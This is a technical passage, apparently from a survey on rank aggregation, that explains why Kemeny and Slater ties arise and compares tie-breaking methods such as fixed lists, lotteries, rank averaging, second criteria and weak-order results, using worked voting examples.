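Rejecting the even-split clause can shrink many tied sets, but no anonymous and neutral rule can always return a single ranking. Suppose the ballots are abc, bca and cab. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a turns them into bca, cab and abc, so the three voters have only exchanged ballots. An anonymous rule must therefore return the same ranking as before. A neutral rule must return the renamed ranking, which is always different because renaming changes the alternative in first place.

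The argument doesn't depend on distance, so it applies to every rule. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, extends it to chess tournaments, sports leagues and other contests. If some renaming exchanges two competitors and leaves all the data unchanged, the data cannot separate them. The tie must then either stand or be broken by something outside the data, such as a coin toss or alphabetical order.

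Breaking ties fairly is harder when the result must be a complete ranking than when it is a single winner. If two voters submit abc and acb, swapping b and c leaves the same two ballots. The swap doesn't affect the choice of a as winner, but it changes every ranking of all three. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, shows that ties can be broken fairly exactly when at least one tied result stays the same under every renaming of the alternatives that leaves the ballot counts unchanged. Xia also proves that any anonymous and neutral rule has a tie-breaking method that preserves both properties wherever this condition allows.

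Renaming the alternatives always changes the five ballots in the running example. Only d and a have a margin of 3 between them, so any renaming that preserved the ballots would have to keep both in place, and swapping b and c would reverse the majority between them. The three-way tie is therefore a numerical coincidence, and the squared distances can break it fairly.

A longer series of comparisons would settle every tie except those due to symmetry. After comparing squared distances, a rule could count how many ballots are identical to each tied ranking, then how many match it with the first two places swapped, and so on through every possible rearrangement. If two rankings still tie at the end, renaming the alternatives so that one ranking becomes the other must leave the ballot counts unchanged. The rule is still reinforcing because each comparison adds up scores over voters.

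### When the number of voters prevents symmetry

With some numbers of voters, the ballots cannot be symmetric. Bubboloni and Gori (2019), in *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, report that an anonymous, neutral rule can always return a single ranking exactly when no whole number from 2 up to the number of alternatives divides the number of voters.

To see why, suppose a renaming of the alternatives leaves the ballot counts unchanged. Repeating it some number of times gives a renaming that restores the original names after a prime number of steps, p, which is no larger than the number of alternatives. This new renaming changes every ballot, so the possible rankings fall into sets of p with equal counts, and p divides the number of voters. Conversely, if a prime p no larger than the number of alternatives divides the number of voters, they can submit the p rotations of p alternatives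 equally often, with any others in a fixed order below.

| Voters | Alternatives | Smallest such divisor | Can a fair rule always return one ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | no |
| 5 | 4 | none | yes |
| 7 | 6 | none | yes |
| 9 | 27 | 3 | no |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | no |
| 101 | 100 | none | yes |

The third row is Truchon's example with seven judges and six skaters, in which six rankings tie. Because the example meets the condition, a fair rule could narrow them to one. The fourth row is a panel of nine judges for the 2002 short programme. With ten alternatives, only 48 of every 210 consecutive numbers of voters meet the condition.

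The condition helps only rules that use the ballots. For rules that use only the majority arrows, Kruger and Airiau look for neutral ways to shrink the tied set, though they don't expect to reach a single winner every time (*Refinements and randomised versions of some tournament solutions*).

### Giving up part of the symmetry

If the rule must return a single ranking, the simplest repair is to fix a priority list of all possible rankings in advance and return the tied ranking that is highest on the list. This keeps anonymity and reinforcement. If two groups both return r, then r is in both tied sets. The merged group's tied set is the overlap of those two sets, so it contains r and no ranking higher on the list, and the merged group also returns r.

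Breaking ties with a fixed list gives up neutrality, as *Strategy-proof aggregation rules in median semilattices with applications to preference aggregation* (2022) notes. If the list is alphabetical, the three-voter cycle always gives abc, whatever the names stand for. Letting one voter's ballot decide ties can preserve neutrality, but it gives up anonymity.

Bubboloni and Gori show that smaller concessions can be enough. Suppose the rule must treat voters alike only within certain groups, such as senior and junior judges, and alternatives alike only within certain classes. For the Kemeny rule, a single-valued version with these symmetries exists exactly when:

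gcd(sizes of the voter groups, product of the factorials of the class sizes) = 1

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides all the numbers listed. For nine judges and 27 skaters, one judge with a special role is enough, because the group sizes are then 1 and 8. A split into five senior and four junior judges also works, since 5 and 4 have no common divisor above 1, but a split into six and three does not, since 3 divides both. On a panel of ten, two chairs of equal standing are not enough, because 2 and 8 are both even.

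The rule can instead give up some equal treatment of the alternatives. If a prior order divides the 27 skaters into 13 pairs and one single skater, and the rule treats skaters alike only within a pair, the product is 2¹³. Nine is odd, so the rule can treat all nine judges equally.

### How often symmetry fails in large electorates

A priority list matters only when there is a tie. In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, Xia (2020) calculated how quickly the problem shrinks as the number of voters, n, grows, for rules that elect a single winner from a fixed number of alternatives, m. In the model, each voter independently casts a random ballot. An adversary chooses each voter's ballot probabilities from a permitted set of distributions, all of which give every ranking at least some minimum probability.

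Xia finds that if the adversary can make opinion perfectly balanced, breaking ties in a points rule such as Borda with a fixed list or a fixed voter violates one of the symmetries with probability of order 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. This is roughly the chance that two totals of random votes are exactly equal. A Kemeny tie between two sets of reversals is also an exact equality between two totals, so it should become rarer at about the same rate as n grows.

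Xia's alternative breaks ties using the most common ballot among those whose count no other ballot shares. It fails only if every possible ranking has the same count as another, which requires at least m!/2 equalities for m alternatives. With n voters, each equality multiplies the probability by about 1/√n, so the probability of failure is of order n^(−m!/4). For three alternatives and 10,000 voters, ignoring constant factors, that is one in a million, compared with one in a hundred for a fixed list. No method does better when m is even. For complete rankings the same limit should hold for every m, because swapping two alternatives changes every ranking.

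These rates are a poor guide to small panels. When three voters rank three alternatives, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of ballots produce a three-way cycle. If the voters rank at random, there is therefore a 1 in 18 chance that no fair rule can return a single ranking.

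## Methods for choosing one ranking from the tied set

In the three rankings that tie on the five ballots, dabc, bdac and bcda, either b or d comes first, and a comes second, third or last. Cameron (2021), in *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data*, gives a programme with 0/1 variables that finds the largest distance between two of the closest rankings without listing the others. Here that distance is 4 out of a possible 6, so the choice of tie-break can change most of the result.

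### A fixed list, or whatever the solver finds first

The simplest method is to agree on a priority order of the alternatives before the ballots arrive. Among the tied rankings, one keeps those whose first alternative is highest in this order, then those whose second alternative is highest, and so on until one ranking remains. If the order is alphabetical, b comes before d in the comparison of first places, which leaves bdac and bcda. In second place, c comes before d, so the result is bcda.

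A closest ranking can be chosen without listing the whole tied set. Forcing a to the top raises the minimum distance from 13 to 14, so no closest ranking starts with a. Forcing b to the top leaves the minimum at 13, so at least one closest ranking starts with b. The same test then settles second and third place.

Research on voting usually relies on such lists, often without saying so. Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind, in *On the Complexity of Voting Manipulation under Randomized Tie-Breaking*, note that most work on how hard it is to manipulate an election assumes that ties are broken alphabetically. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) explicitly assumes that a fixed ranking of the candidates breaks ties, and it counts a guarantee only if it holds for every such ranking.

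That precaution suits a theorem, but a committee has to use one particular list. If b were named z, the tied rankings would be dazc, zdac and zcda, and the alphabetical list would select dazc, which places the renamed alternative third instead of first. Anyone who writes the list after seeing the tied set can obtain any ranking in it by using that ranking as the list.

With a fixed list, one voter's withdrawal can also reverse the whole ranking. *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings* (2023) shows this with two opposed camps. Suppose 50 voters rank ten alternatives from 1 to 10 and 51 rank them from 10 to 1. The only Kemeny ranking is 10 to 1. If one of the 51 withdraws, every pair splits evenly, all 3,628,800 rankings tie, and a list in numerical order returns 1 to 10. Similar examples exist for every tie-breaking method that does not use chance and always returns a strict ranking.

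Software often breaks ties by an order that nobody chose. A solver that looks for one closest ranking stops once it has proved that nothing is closer, and its output does not show whether other rankings tie. For example, a program that tries the 24 rankings in alphabetical order returns bcda if it replaces its best ranking so far only when it finds a strictly closer one, and dabc if it also replaces it when the distances are equal. Whether b comes first or third then depends on whether a programmer typed "<" or "≤", and it may change with the order of the columns in the data file.

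### Drawing lots

Drawing lots treats all alternatives alike before the draw, though not after it. The probabilities depend on whether the draw is among rankings or among possible winners. Drawing from the three tied rankings puts b first with probability 2/3, while drawing from the possible winners gives b and d an equal chance.

The difference comes from a tie lower down. Once b is first, the remaining alternatives a, c and d form a cycle with two equally close repairs, dac and cda, so b comes first in two of the closest rankings. Once d is first, only one order of the others is closest. Someone filling a single post has no reason to make b twice as likely as d because of this tie. Someone publishing the whole ranking may prefer to give each ranking an equal chance. Drawing place by place, with equal chances for the alternatives still possible at each step, gives dabc a probability of one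 half and bdac and bcda a quarter each.

Drawing lots among the possible winners is also easier than drawing lots among all the closest rankings. It only requires checking, for each alternative, whether some closest ranking puts it first, which Madarasi calls the Kemeny Winner problem. Giving every closest ranking an equal chance requires listing them all or sampling evenly from them.

One can also rank the alternatives without chance by putting all the possible winners in a top tier, removing them, applying the rule to the rest, and repeating. On the five ballots this gives b and d level, then a, then c. But with this method an alternative can fall below another after winning one more comparison. *Remarks on Example 10*, a note that accompanies an article on ranking by repeated choice, describes a tournament on nine alternatives with 40 Slater rankings, each of which reverses 10 of the 36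 arrows. Six alternatives come first in at least one of them. With those six removed, the other three rank 9, 3, 5. If 9 beats 1 instead of losing to it, there are only 11 Slater rankings, with 2, 7 and 8 as possible winners. The other six alternatives then have a single Slater ranking, which has 3 first and 9 fourth, so 9 has fallen from above 3 to below it.

The choice of tie-breaking method can also affect how hard it is for a voter to find a dishonest ballot that improves the result. In *Ties Matter*, Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues compare an even draw among tied candidates with picking a voter at random and using that voter's order of them. They find that the difficulty of computing a manipulating ballot under one method has no general connection to its difficulty under the other. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, in *General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice*, point out that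 tie-breaking can change both the axioms a rule satisfies and how hard the rule is to compute.

Organisers can combine a random draw with a fixed list by drawing the order of the alternatives in public before anyone votes. The draw treats the alternatives alike, nobody can repeat it until they like the outcome, and anyone can later reproduce the result from the ballots and the list. Feys includes draws made before a tournament starts among the outside information that sports use when match records leave players tied.

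### Letting a ballot decide

The lot can instead select a voter, whose ballot serves as the priority list. The five ballots give the following results.

| Ballot drawn | Result |
|---|---|
| abcd | bcda |
| bcda | bcda |
| bdac | bdac |
| cdab | dabc |
| dacb | dabc |

With a random ballot, b comes first three times in five, which is the share of voters who prefer b to d. The draw therefore depends on the voters' opinions, unlike drawing lots over rankings or over winners. It also makes bcda and dabc each twice as likely to be chosen as bdac.

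Xia's *most popular singleton ranking* method breaks ties without randomness. It counts how many voters submitted each ranking, sets aside any rankings with equal counts, and uses the most common remaining ranking to break the tie. If no count is unique, it uses a backup method.

It gives no answer on the five ballots. Five rankings have one vote each and the other 19 have none, so no count is unique, although a symmetric method could settle this tie. Xia's later method, most-favourable-permutation tie-breaking, can settle such ties. Once the tied set is known, it takes polynomial time when the ballots are full rankings. *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2024) explains that rules of this type are the best choice under every assumption about how likely different ballots are.

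The ballot that breaks the tie can be unrepresentative even when the method is symmetric. Suppose two voters submit abc, two submit cab and one submits bca, so that the Kemeny rankings are abc and cab. The most popular singleton is bca, because abc and cab share a count of two and the three rankings that nobody submitted share a count of zero. That single voter's ballot ranks c above a, so c wins.

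### Averaging the places

Averaging combines all the tied rankings instead of picking one. Muravyov and colleagues add up each alternative's positions across the tied rankings and sort the alternatives by this sum. Alternatives with equal sums remain tied.

| Alternative | in dabc | in bdac | in bcda | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| d | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| a | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

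The result is bdac, which happens to be one of the three tied rankings. It lies between the other two and is two swaps from each.

The average of closest rankings is not always a closest ranking. For skaters T, U and V in the 2002 Olympic short programme, the Kemeny rankings were UTV and TVU. The places add up to 3 for T, 4 for U and 5 for V, so the average is TUV. UTV reverses only the majority for V over U, and TVU reverses only the majority for U over T, but TUV reverses both. These two majorities have the same margin, so the total margin TUV reverses is twice that of either Kemeny ranking.

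Muravyov and colleagues state that sorting the alternatives by their rank sums across the tied rankings guarantees an exact single optimal ranking for any tied set. They argue that this is the same as applying the Borda count with the tied rankings as ballots, and that Young proved in 1974 that Borda's is the only rule with four attractive properties. The equivalence is correct, but Young's theorem is about choosing winners from ballots and does not imply that the outcome is close to the original ballots.

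In their own worked example, the method gives a reasonable summary of the two Kemeny rankings that is not itself a Kemeny ranking. Five voters rank six alternatives, some with ties, and the Kemeny rankings are 421365 and 425136. The rank sums give 4, 2, 1, then 3 and 5 tied, then 6. On the paper's scale, a reversed preference counts 2, and a pair that only one of the two rankings ties counts 1. Both Kemeny rankings are at distance 58 from the ballots. The final ranking is at distance 59, or 60 if 3 and 5 are put in either strict order. It also places 5 above 6, although three of the five voters prefer 6. Muravyov and Emelyanova (2021), in *Kemeny rule for preference aggregation*, present a later version based on a weighted tournament built from the tied set, and justify it partly by the idea that a good summary lies between the rankings it summarises. The three-skater example shows why this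 is not enough, since TUV lies exactly between UTV and TVU, one swap from each.

Truchon starts from the same average but accepts it as the *mean Kemeny ranking* only if it agrees with at least one Kemeny ranking on every pair, counting a tie in the average as agreement. Otherwise Truchon rejects it, because the Kemeny ranking is meant to be the most probable true order and the average would be less probable than any of the rankings averaged.

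The larger cycle in the same competition passes the test. The four tied orders of skaters F to K give these average places:

| Skater | F | G | H | I | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average place | 6 | 7.25 | 8.25 | 9.25 | 10 | 10.25 |

The average order is FGHIJK, one of the four. Only a quarter of a place separates J and K, so even when averaging succeeds, the margin can be very small. In another of Truchon's examples, the three skaters at the bottom of the ranking form a symmetric cycle, and each takes each of the last three places once. The average puts them level, which Truchon regards as fair because nothing separates them.

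In the seven-judge example, averaging the six Kemeny rankings produces a ranking that is not one of them. The rank sums are 10 for E, 14 for D, 16 for A, 26 for B, 28 for F and 32 for C, so the average ranking is EDABFC. It reverses seven majorities with a margin of 1, while each Kemeny ranking reverses five.

When no mean ranking exists, Truchon suggests picking a Kemeny ranking at random or taking the one closest to the Borda or Copeland ranking. For T, U and V, neither the Borda nor the Copeland ranking breaks the tie, so Truchon chose TVU "for no particular reason". In the seven-judge example, Truchon chose EABCDF because it had been the only Kemeny ranking before three judges revised their ballots.

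The method chosen can affect research results. When Truchon compared the Kemeny rule with the skating union's 1998 rule on 30 competitions, Truchon's fallback was to use the Kemeny ranking closest to the Copeland ranking, which the 1998 rule computes first. This was meant to minimise the disagreement between the two rules, so the reported differences are at the low end of what the tied sets allow.

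Truchon and Gordon (2007), in *Statistical Comparison of Aggregation Rules for Votes*, found a similar effect in simulations. They generated ballots from judges who ordered every pair correctly with the same probability, 0.75, and measured how far each rule's result was from the true order. The Kemeny rankings are the most likely orders under this assumption. But a rule that assumes, slightly wrongly here, that judges are better at telling distant alternatives apart did slightly better for four to six alternatives. Their best explanation is how they handled ties, using the mean ranking where it existed and otherwise one near the Copeland ranking. The effect was small, but large enough to reverse the order of the two rules.

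Averaging can also be impractical because it requires the complete tied set, which can contain millions of rankings. One could estimate the average places from a sample, but it would have to be large to detect small gaps such as the one between J and K.

### Applying a second criterion

Another approach is to compare the tied rankings using information the rule ignored, which for the Slater rule is naturally the size of the margins. If the first of the five voters had submitted abdc, the Slater rankings would have been abdc, bdac and dabc, each of which reverses one arrow. The margins of those arrows are 3, 1 and 1 respectively, so abdc drops out and the other two remain tied.

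This method still differs from the Kemeny rule because it minimizes the number of reversed arrows before using the margins. The original five ballots produce no Slater tie, so the margins are not used.

The Kemeny rule already uses the pairwise margins, so a second criterion for choosing among tied rankings must use other information. The ballots also show how the disagreement is spread across voters.

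| Ranking | Distances to the five ballots | Largest | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| dabc | 3, 4, 2, 3, 1 | 4 | 39 |
| bdac | 3, 2, 0, 5, 3 | 5 | 47 |
| bcda | 3, 0, 2, 3, 5 | 5 | 47 |

Minimizing the worst distance selects dabc, as does minimizing the sum of squares. The other two tied rankings each match one voter's ballot exactly but contradict another voter on five of the six pairs. Which criterion is better depends on the number of voters. A single extreme ballot can decide the worst distance. In a large electorate, this criterion usually doesn't break the tie, because once every possible ranking has at least one supporter, each tied ranking is at the maximum distance from somebody. The sum of squares takes every voter into account and still distinguishes between rankings.

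Both criteria depend on the individual ballots. An electorate of one abcd, two dabc and two cbda has the same pair counts as the running example, and therefore the same three Kemeny rankings. The distances to these five ballots, in that order, are 3, 0, 0, 5, 5 for dabc, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3 for bdac and 3, 4, 4, 1, 1 for bcda. The largest distance and the sum of squares both select bdac, a compromise between the dabc and cbda voters.

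A second vote among the tied rankings would not break the tie if each of the five voters prefers whichever ranking is closer to their own ballot. They would split 2 to 2 between dabc and bdac, 2 to 2 between bdac and bcda, and 1 to 1 between dabc and bcda, with the rest indifferent.

A third possibility is to choose the tied ranking closest to the result of another rule. In the running example, Borda gives b and d 8 points each and a and c 7 points each. Of the three tied rankings, only bdac puts b and d above a and c, so it is closest to the Borda ranking. It is also closest to the Copeland ranking, which puts a and b level, above c and d. In the seven-judge example, however, the Borda ranking has E first, then B and D level, then A and F level, then C. Four of the six Kemeny rankings tie as closest to it, and Truchon's choice, EABCDF, is not among them.

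A criterion that counts pairs, such as closeness to the Borda ranking, needs only one run of the solver. One multiplies every margin by a number larger than the number of pairs, here 7, and adds 1 to the margin of each pair in the direction of the Borda ranking. The additions total at most 6, so they cannot outweigh a difference in the original distances. The reversed margins then total 13 for dabc, 12 for bdac and 13 for bcda, so the solver returns bdac. To minimise the largest distance to any voter, an integer programme can fix the total distance at 13 and minimise a number that no voter's distance may exceed.

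Many competitions apply several criteria in order. Before 1998, the skating union compared skaters by the median place they received, then by the number of judges who gave that place or better, then by the sum of those places, and finally by the sum of all places. Chess tournaments and football leagues use similar sequences, and Feys notes that these often end with drawing lots or alphabetical order.

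The result can depend on whether the Kemeny rankings are found before scores are applied. The skating union's 1998 rule ranks by Copeland score and breaks ties by Borda points. On the five ballots, this gives badc, which is at distance 16 from the ballots and is the exact reverse of one voter's ballot. Each score selects bdac when used only to choose among the Kemeny rankings.

### Changing the distance

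Some people avoid the tie by replacing the Kemeny rule with the squared Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the smallest sum of squared distances among all rankings. On the five ballots it returns dabc, as the second criterion did. Every ranking outside the tied set has a total distance of at least 14, and the squares of five whole numbers that add up to 14 or more add up to at least 40, while the sum for dabc is 39.

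Using squares only to break Kemeny ties can give a different result from using the squared rule on its own when the Kemeny rule has no tie. Lederer and colleagues combined a price ranking and a review ranking of six hotels in New Haven, which disagree on ten pairs. With 70 per cent of the weight on price, the squared rule follows the price ranking on seven of those pairs and the review ranking on three. The Kemeny rule returns only the price ranking, so there is no tie for squares to break. The squared rule can also tie. If one voter submits abc and another cba, it returns four rankings.

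A more drastic change is to fit numbers instead of choosing an order. *Least-squares ranking* gives each alternative x a score s(x) and tries to make the difference between two scores match the margin between the alternatives. It minimises:

sum over all pairs of (margin of x over y − (s(x) − s(y)))²

If the scores must add up to zero, exactly one set of scores is best. No search is necessary, because when all voters have ranked all m alternatives, the solution is simply:

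s(x) = (sum of the margins of x over every other alternative) / m

A defeat enters this sum as a negative margin. The sum equals twice the Borda points of x minus n(m − 1), where n is the number of voters, so the scores put the alternatives in the same order as Borda. On the five ballots, b and d each score 1/4 and a and c each score −1/4, which shows that the scores can be unique without giving a strict ranking.

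These scores also describe the ballots poorly. The squares of the six margins add up to 14, and the fitted differences account for only 1 of that. The other 13 is the cyclic part of the majorities, which no set of scores can reproduce. The cycles cancel out in least squares, whereas the Kemeny rule must reverse some of their arrows.

Least squares also violates the majority principle. Suppose three voters submit abc and two submit bca. There is no cycle, and the Kemeny rule returns abc, the ranking that a majority submitted. The margins are 1 for a over b, 1 for a over c and 5 for b over c. The least-squares scores are 2/3 for a, 4/3 for b and −2 for c, so b comes first. Adopting least squares to avoid ties can therefore change the result of elections that had no tie.

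### The methods side by side

In the table, a "symmetric" method treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike. Drawing lots is symmetric only before the draw. Parentheses in a result enclose tied alternatives.

| Method | Result on the five ballots | Symmetric? | Stays in the tied set? | Needs the whole set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical list | bcda | no | yes | no |
| First ranking the solver finds | depends on the program | usually not | yes | no |
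| Lot over rankings | each 1 in 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Lot over possible winners, place by place | dabc 1 in 2, others 1 in 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Random voter's ballot as list | bcda and dabc 2 in 5, bdac 1 in 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Most popular singleton ranking | none, needs a backup | yes | yes | no |
| Tiers of possible winners | (bd)ac | yes | not always | no |
| Rank sums | bdac | yes | not always | yes |
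| Mean Kemeny ranking | bdac | yes | agrees with a member, or gives no result | yes |
| Margins, for Slater ties | abcd, no tie to break | yes | yes | no |
| Smallest worst distance | dabc | yes | yes | no |
| Smallest sum of squares | dabc | yes | yes | no |
| Closest to Borda | bdac | yes | yes | no |
| Least-squares scores | (bd)(ac) | yes | not always | no |

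## Reporting the tie instead of breaking it

An organiser who does not want to choose among dabc, bdac and bcda can publish all three. A list of eight rankings, as in the 2002 Olympic short programme, is harder to read, and a list of thousands is too long to be useful. Shorter reports are possible, but each leaves out some information.

### Comparisons that every closest ranking shares

The three Kemeny rankings of the five ballots agree on only two comparisons, d above a and b above c. Readers can rely on these because no tie-break that picks one of the three rankings can reverse them. The forced-order test for tied rankings finds such comparisons, though it is hard to compute.

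Readers cannot tell which rankings tied from the shared comparisons alone. Six rankings put d above a and b above c, but dbac and bdca are at distance 14 from the ballots, while dbca is at 15. A reader who fills in the missing comparisons freely may therefore choose a ranking that is not among the closest.

In every tie with an odd number of strict ballots, the comparisons shared by all the tied rankings also allow some ranking that is not closest. If a list of comparisons allows several rankings, at least two of them differ only by a swap of neighbours. That swap changes the total distance by the margin between the neighbours, which is odd and so cannot be 0, so the two rankings cannot both be closest. With an even number of voters, the shared comparisons can describe the tied set exactly. They do whenever the majorities form no cycle, because the closest rankings are then all those that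 respect every majority.

In the 2002 short programme, the eight Kemeny rankings agree on 344 of the 351 pairs of skaters. Thirty rankings satisfy all 344 comparisons, but 22 of them are not Kemeny rankings. These comparisons would still settle most practical questions, such as whether one skater finished ahead of another.

Some comparisons shared by all the closest rankings can be found without computing any of those rankings. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (Kawashima and Sukegawa, 2026) describes a test by Ando and colleagues. If a majority prefers x to y, and no chain of majorities leads back from y to x, then every closest ranking puts x above y. Evenly split pairs do not count as links in the chain. Suppose two voters submit abc, one bca and one cab. The extended Condorcet criterion cannot separate any of the three candidates because a and c are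 evenly split. The stronger test puts a above b and b above c, which determines the whole ranking. On the five ballots, the test does not fix the order of any pair, since every majority there is part of a cycle.

### Allowing ties in the result

A *weak order* is a ranking in which some alternatives may share a place. To measure how far a weak order is from a ballot, Kemeny used what is now called the *Kemeny-Snell distance*. Each pair of alternatives adds 0, 1 or 2:

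| Published result | Voter prefers x | Voter ranks them level | Voter prefers y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x above y | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x and y level | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y above x | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Between two strict rankings, this is twice the Kendall tau distance. Kemeny and Snell proved in 1962 that only this measure satisfies their axioms (recounted in Romano, Coraggio and colleagues, 2026, *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*). The axioms require, among other things, that renaming the alternatives changes no distance and that the smallest positive distance is 1.

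Allowing weak orders does not help with a tie when the ballots are strict. Suppose p voters prefer x to y and q prefer y to x. Putting x above y adds 2q to the total distance from the ballots, putting y above x adds 2p, and ranking them level adds p + q, the average of the two. Now take any weak order with a group of level alternatives, and make two strict versions of the group, one in some order and one in the reverse order, leaving everything else unchanged. Each pair in the group adds 2q in one version and 2p in the other, so the weak order's total distance is the average of the two versions' distances. At least one version is therefore at least as close to the ballots as the weak order. Romano and colleagues use this argument to show that some strict ranking is always among the closest weak orders.

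The argument also shows when a weak order with ties can be among the closest. If it is, neither strict version can be closer, so both must be at the same distance as the tie. This holds for every order of the tied group, so all of them are equally close. Swapping two neighbours changes the total distance by twice their margin, so every pair in the group must split evenly. An odd number of strict ballots cannot split evenly, so in that case no closest weak order contains a tie.

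On the five ballots, the three Kemeny rankings each have a Kemeny-Snell total of 26. The weak order (bd)ac, which ties the two possible winners, has a total of 27, and a four-way tie has a total of 30. Even in the three-voter cycle abc, bca, cab, where nothing distinguishes the alternatives, a three-way tie has a total of 9, while each of the three Kemeny rankings has a total of 8.

With an even number of voters, allowing weak orders can enlarge the tied set. The two ballots abcd and bdac have five closest strict rankings. Allowing weak orders adds six more: (ab)cd, (ab)dc, ab(cd), ba(cd), b(ad)c and (ab)(cd).

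### The price of a tie

These results depend on counting a tie as half of a full disagreement. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) uses the same penalty in a method that judges voting rules by how similar their results are for two groups of voters. Without a penalty for ties, a rule that always ranked everything as tied would get a perfect score.

Other measures favour ties more. The *optimal bucket order* is the weak order closest to a table showing the share of voters who prefer each alternative to each other one. For this comparison, the weak order has its own table, with 1 for "above", 0 for "below" and ½ for "level". If 51 of 100 voters prefer a to b, the entry in the voters' table is 0.51, which is much closer to ½ than to 1. The optimal bucket order therefore ranks a and b level, as Romano and colleagues note, while the Kemeny rule puts a above b. For a single pair, "level" is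 the closest entry for any majority below 75 per cent.

On the five ballots, the optimal bucket order ranks all four alternatives level. Its entries differ from the shares by a total of 1.6, compared with at least 3.4 for any other weak order. The result is unique, but it hides the fact that four of the five voters prefer d to a. Readers can take "level" in such a report to mean only that no clear order stood out, not that the alternatives are equally good.

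### When the ballots contain ties

If voters may rank alternatives level, a tie can be the best result for a pair. Suppose p voters prefer x to y, q prefer y to x, and t rank them level. Placing x above y then adds 2q + t to the total distance, placing y above x adds 2p + t, and tying them still adds p + q. The tie adds the least exactly when t is larger than the difference between p and q.

This can resolve a tie between strict rankings. In the three-voter example from Muravyov and colleagues, the ballots are (ac)b, c(ab) and (bc)a, and the strict rankings cab and cba are equally close. One voter ranks a and b level and the other two rank them in opposite orders, so ranking them level gives a smaller total distance than either order. The weak order c(ab) is the unique closest, with a total distance of 4, compared with 5 for cab and cba.

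With more alternatives, the best results for the separate pairs may conflict. If the cheapest results are a level with b, b level with c, and a above c, no weak order contains all three. Kawashima and Sukegawa prove two theorems about which results are certain despite such conflicts. They use a diagram with these arrows:

- one arrow from x to y if "x above y" is the only cheapest result;
- arrows in both directions if a tie is the only cheapest result, or if exactly two of the three results share the lowest cost;
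- no arrow if all three cost the same.

The first theorem is that if an arrow runs from x to y and no path of arrows leads back, every closest weak order puts x strictly above y. To prove this, divide the alternatives into components, where two alternatives share a component if paths lead both ways between them. Take any closest weak order, keep its results within each component, and make every result between components follow the arrows. This creates no conflict, because the arrows between components never lead back. Every pair split between components now has the result that adds least to the distance, so if the original had ranked or tied any of them differently, it would not have been closest.

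The second theorem applies to components in which tying each pair adds no more to the total distance than ranking either member first. At least one closest weak order ties all the members within each such component. If tying a particular pair in such a component adds less distance than either order, every closest weak order ties that pair.

In their example, a tie is the only closest result for a and b, both are best placed above c and d, and tying c and d is as good as putting c first. The closest weak orders are therefore (ab)(cd) and (ab)cd, which both tie a and b above the other two. So even ballots with ties can leave several weak orders equally close. Unlike a tie in an average of several rankings, the tie between a and b means that the voters' own indifference between them outweighed the margin.

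### Asking for tiers or a short list

Some users need only a few tiers. Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, considers a subcommittee that sorts job applicants into three groups: those the full committee should read, those worth a look if the first group is unavailable, and those who are unsuitable. The rule selects the three-tier result that best fits the members' three-tier ballots. For each pair of applicants that a result places in different tiers, its score includes the number of members who agree with that order minus the number who disagree. Pairs in the same tier add nothing.

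Cycles do not affect which two-tier result is best, because a cycle goes down a tier exactly as often as it goes up, so it adds nothing to any result. For strict ballots, the best two-tier result puts the alternatives with above-average Borda scores on top, which is easy to compute. For the five ballots, this is (bd)(ac), with no tie. With three tiers, cycles matter again, and finding the best result is NP-hard. Six three-tier results tie as best for the five ballots, including (bd)ac and b(cd)a.

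Zwicker's rule differs from the Kemeny-Snell approach when the ballots contain ties. If 99 voters rank a and b level and one prefers a, Zwicker's rule gives a point for putting a in a higher tier than b. Under the Kemeny-Snell approach, putting a above b adds 99 to the total distance, while ranking them level adds 1.

A short list is another option, but the closest short list may not be the top of the closest ranking. In the earlier example, where three voters submit abc and two submit bca, the only Kemeny ranking is abc. If the result must name one winner and rank the others level, a(bc) costs 13 and b(ac) costs 11, so b wins. Romano and colleagues show that, with strict ballots, which alternatives make the list depends mainly on their total wins minus losses across all pairwise comparisons, which is a Borda score. A reader of a top-ten list needs to know whether the publisher cut off a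 full ranking or looked for the closest list.

### Slater's rule when a majority is split

The Slater rule needs a winner for every pair, but an even number of voters can split evenly on a pair. A general solution, the *conservative extension*, applies the rule to every way of deciding the split pairs and pools the winners. Akbari, Escobedo and Sefair (2026), in *The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem*, object that q split pairs require solving 2^q hard problems and that the pooled set may be very large.

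They propose drawing arrows in both directions for a split pair, then removing the fewest arrows needed for the rest to fit a weak order. Reversing a majority removes one arrow, as does ranking one alternative in a split pair above the other. Ranking a split pair level removes none. Two alternatives may be level only if arrows run both ways between them.

The two rules choose different winners for the ballots abcd and bdac, which split over a and b, a and d, and c and d. The new rule returns only (ab)(cd), which separates one split pair, a and d, so a and b win. The conservative extension pools the winners from all eight ways of breaking the three ties. In one of them, a beats b, b beats d, d beats a, and all three beat c, so d is a Slater winner. The pooled winners are a, b and d, although both voters prefer b to d. Akbari and colleagues conjecture that their rule generally returns fewer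 winners, as it does here.

Akbari and colleagues designed the method for data on academic hiring, where an arrow's weight is the number of one department's doctoral graduates who teach in another. A strict ranking would have to separate departments that hire from each other about equally. But the weighted version adds no penalty for ranking two departments level if each has hired from the other, even if one hired 10 graduates and the other hired 1. A shared place here means only that the data did not require separating the departments.

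### Publishing several rankings

When the tied set is too large to print, an algorithm can select a few of its members. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* gives algorithms that require only that the selected rankings differ. The user may have requirements unrelated to distance, such as gender or geographic balance, so a widely spaced set may not include a suitable ranking. If there are few closest rankings, the algorithms can also return rankings whose total distance is within a chosen factor of the minimum.

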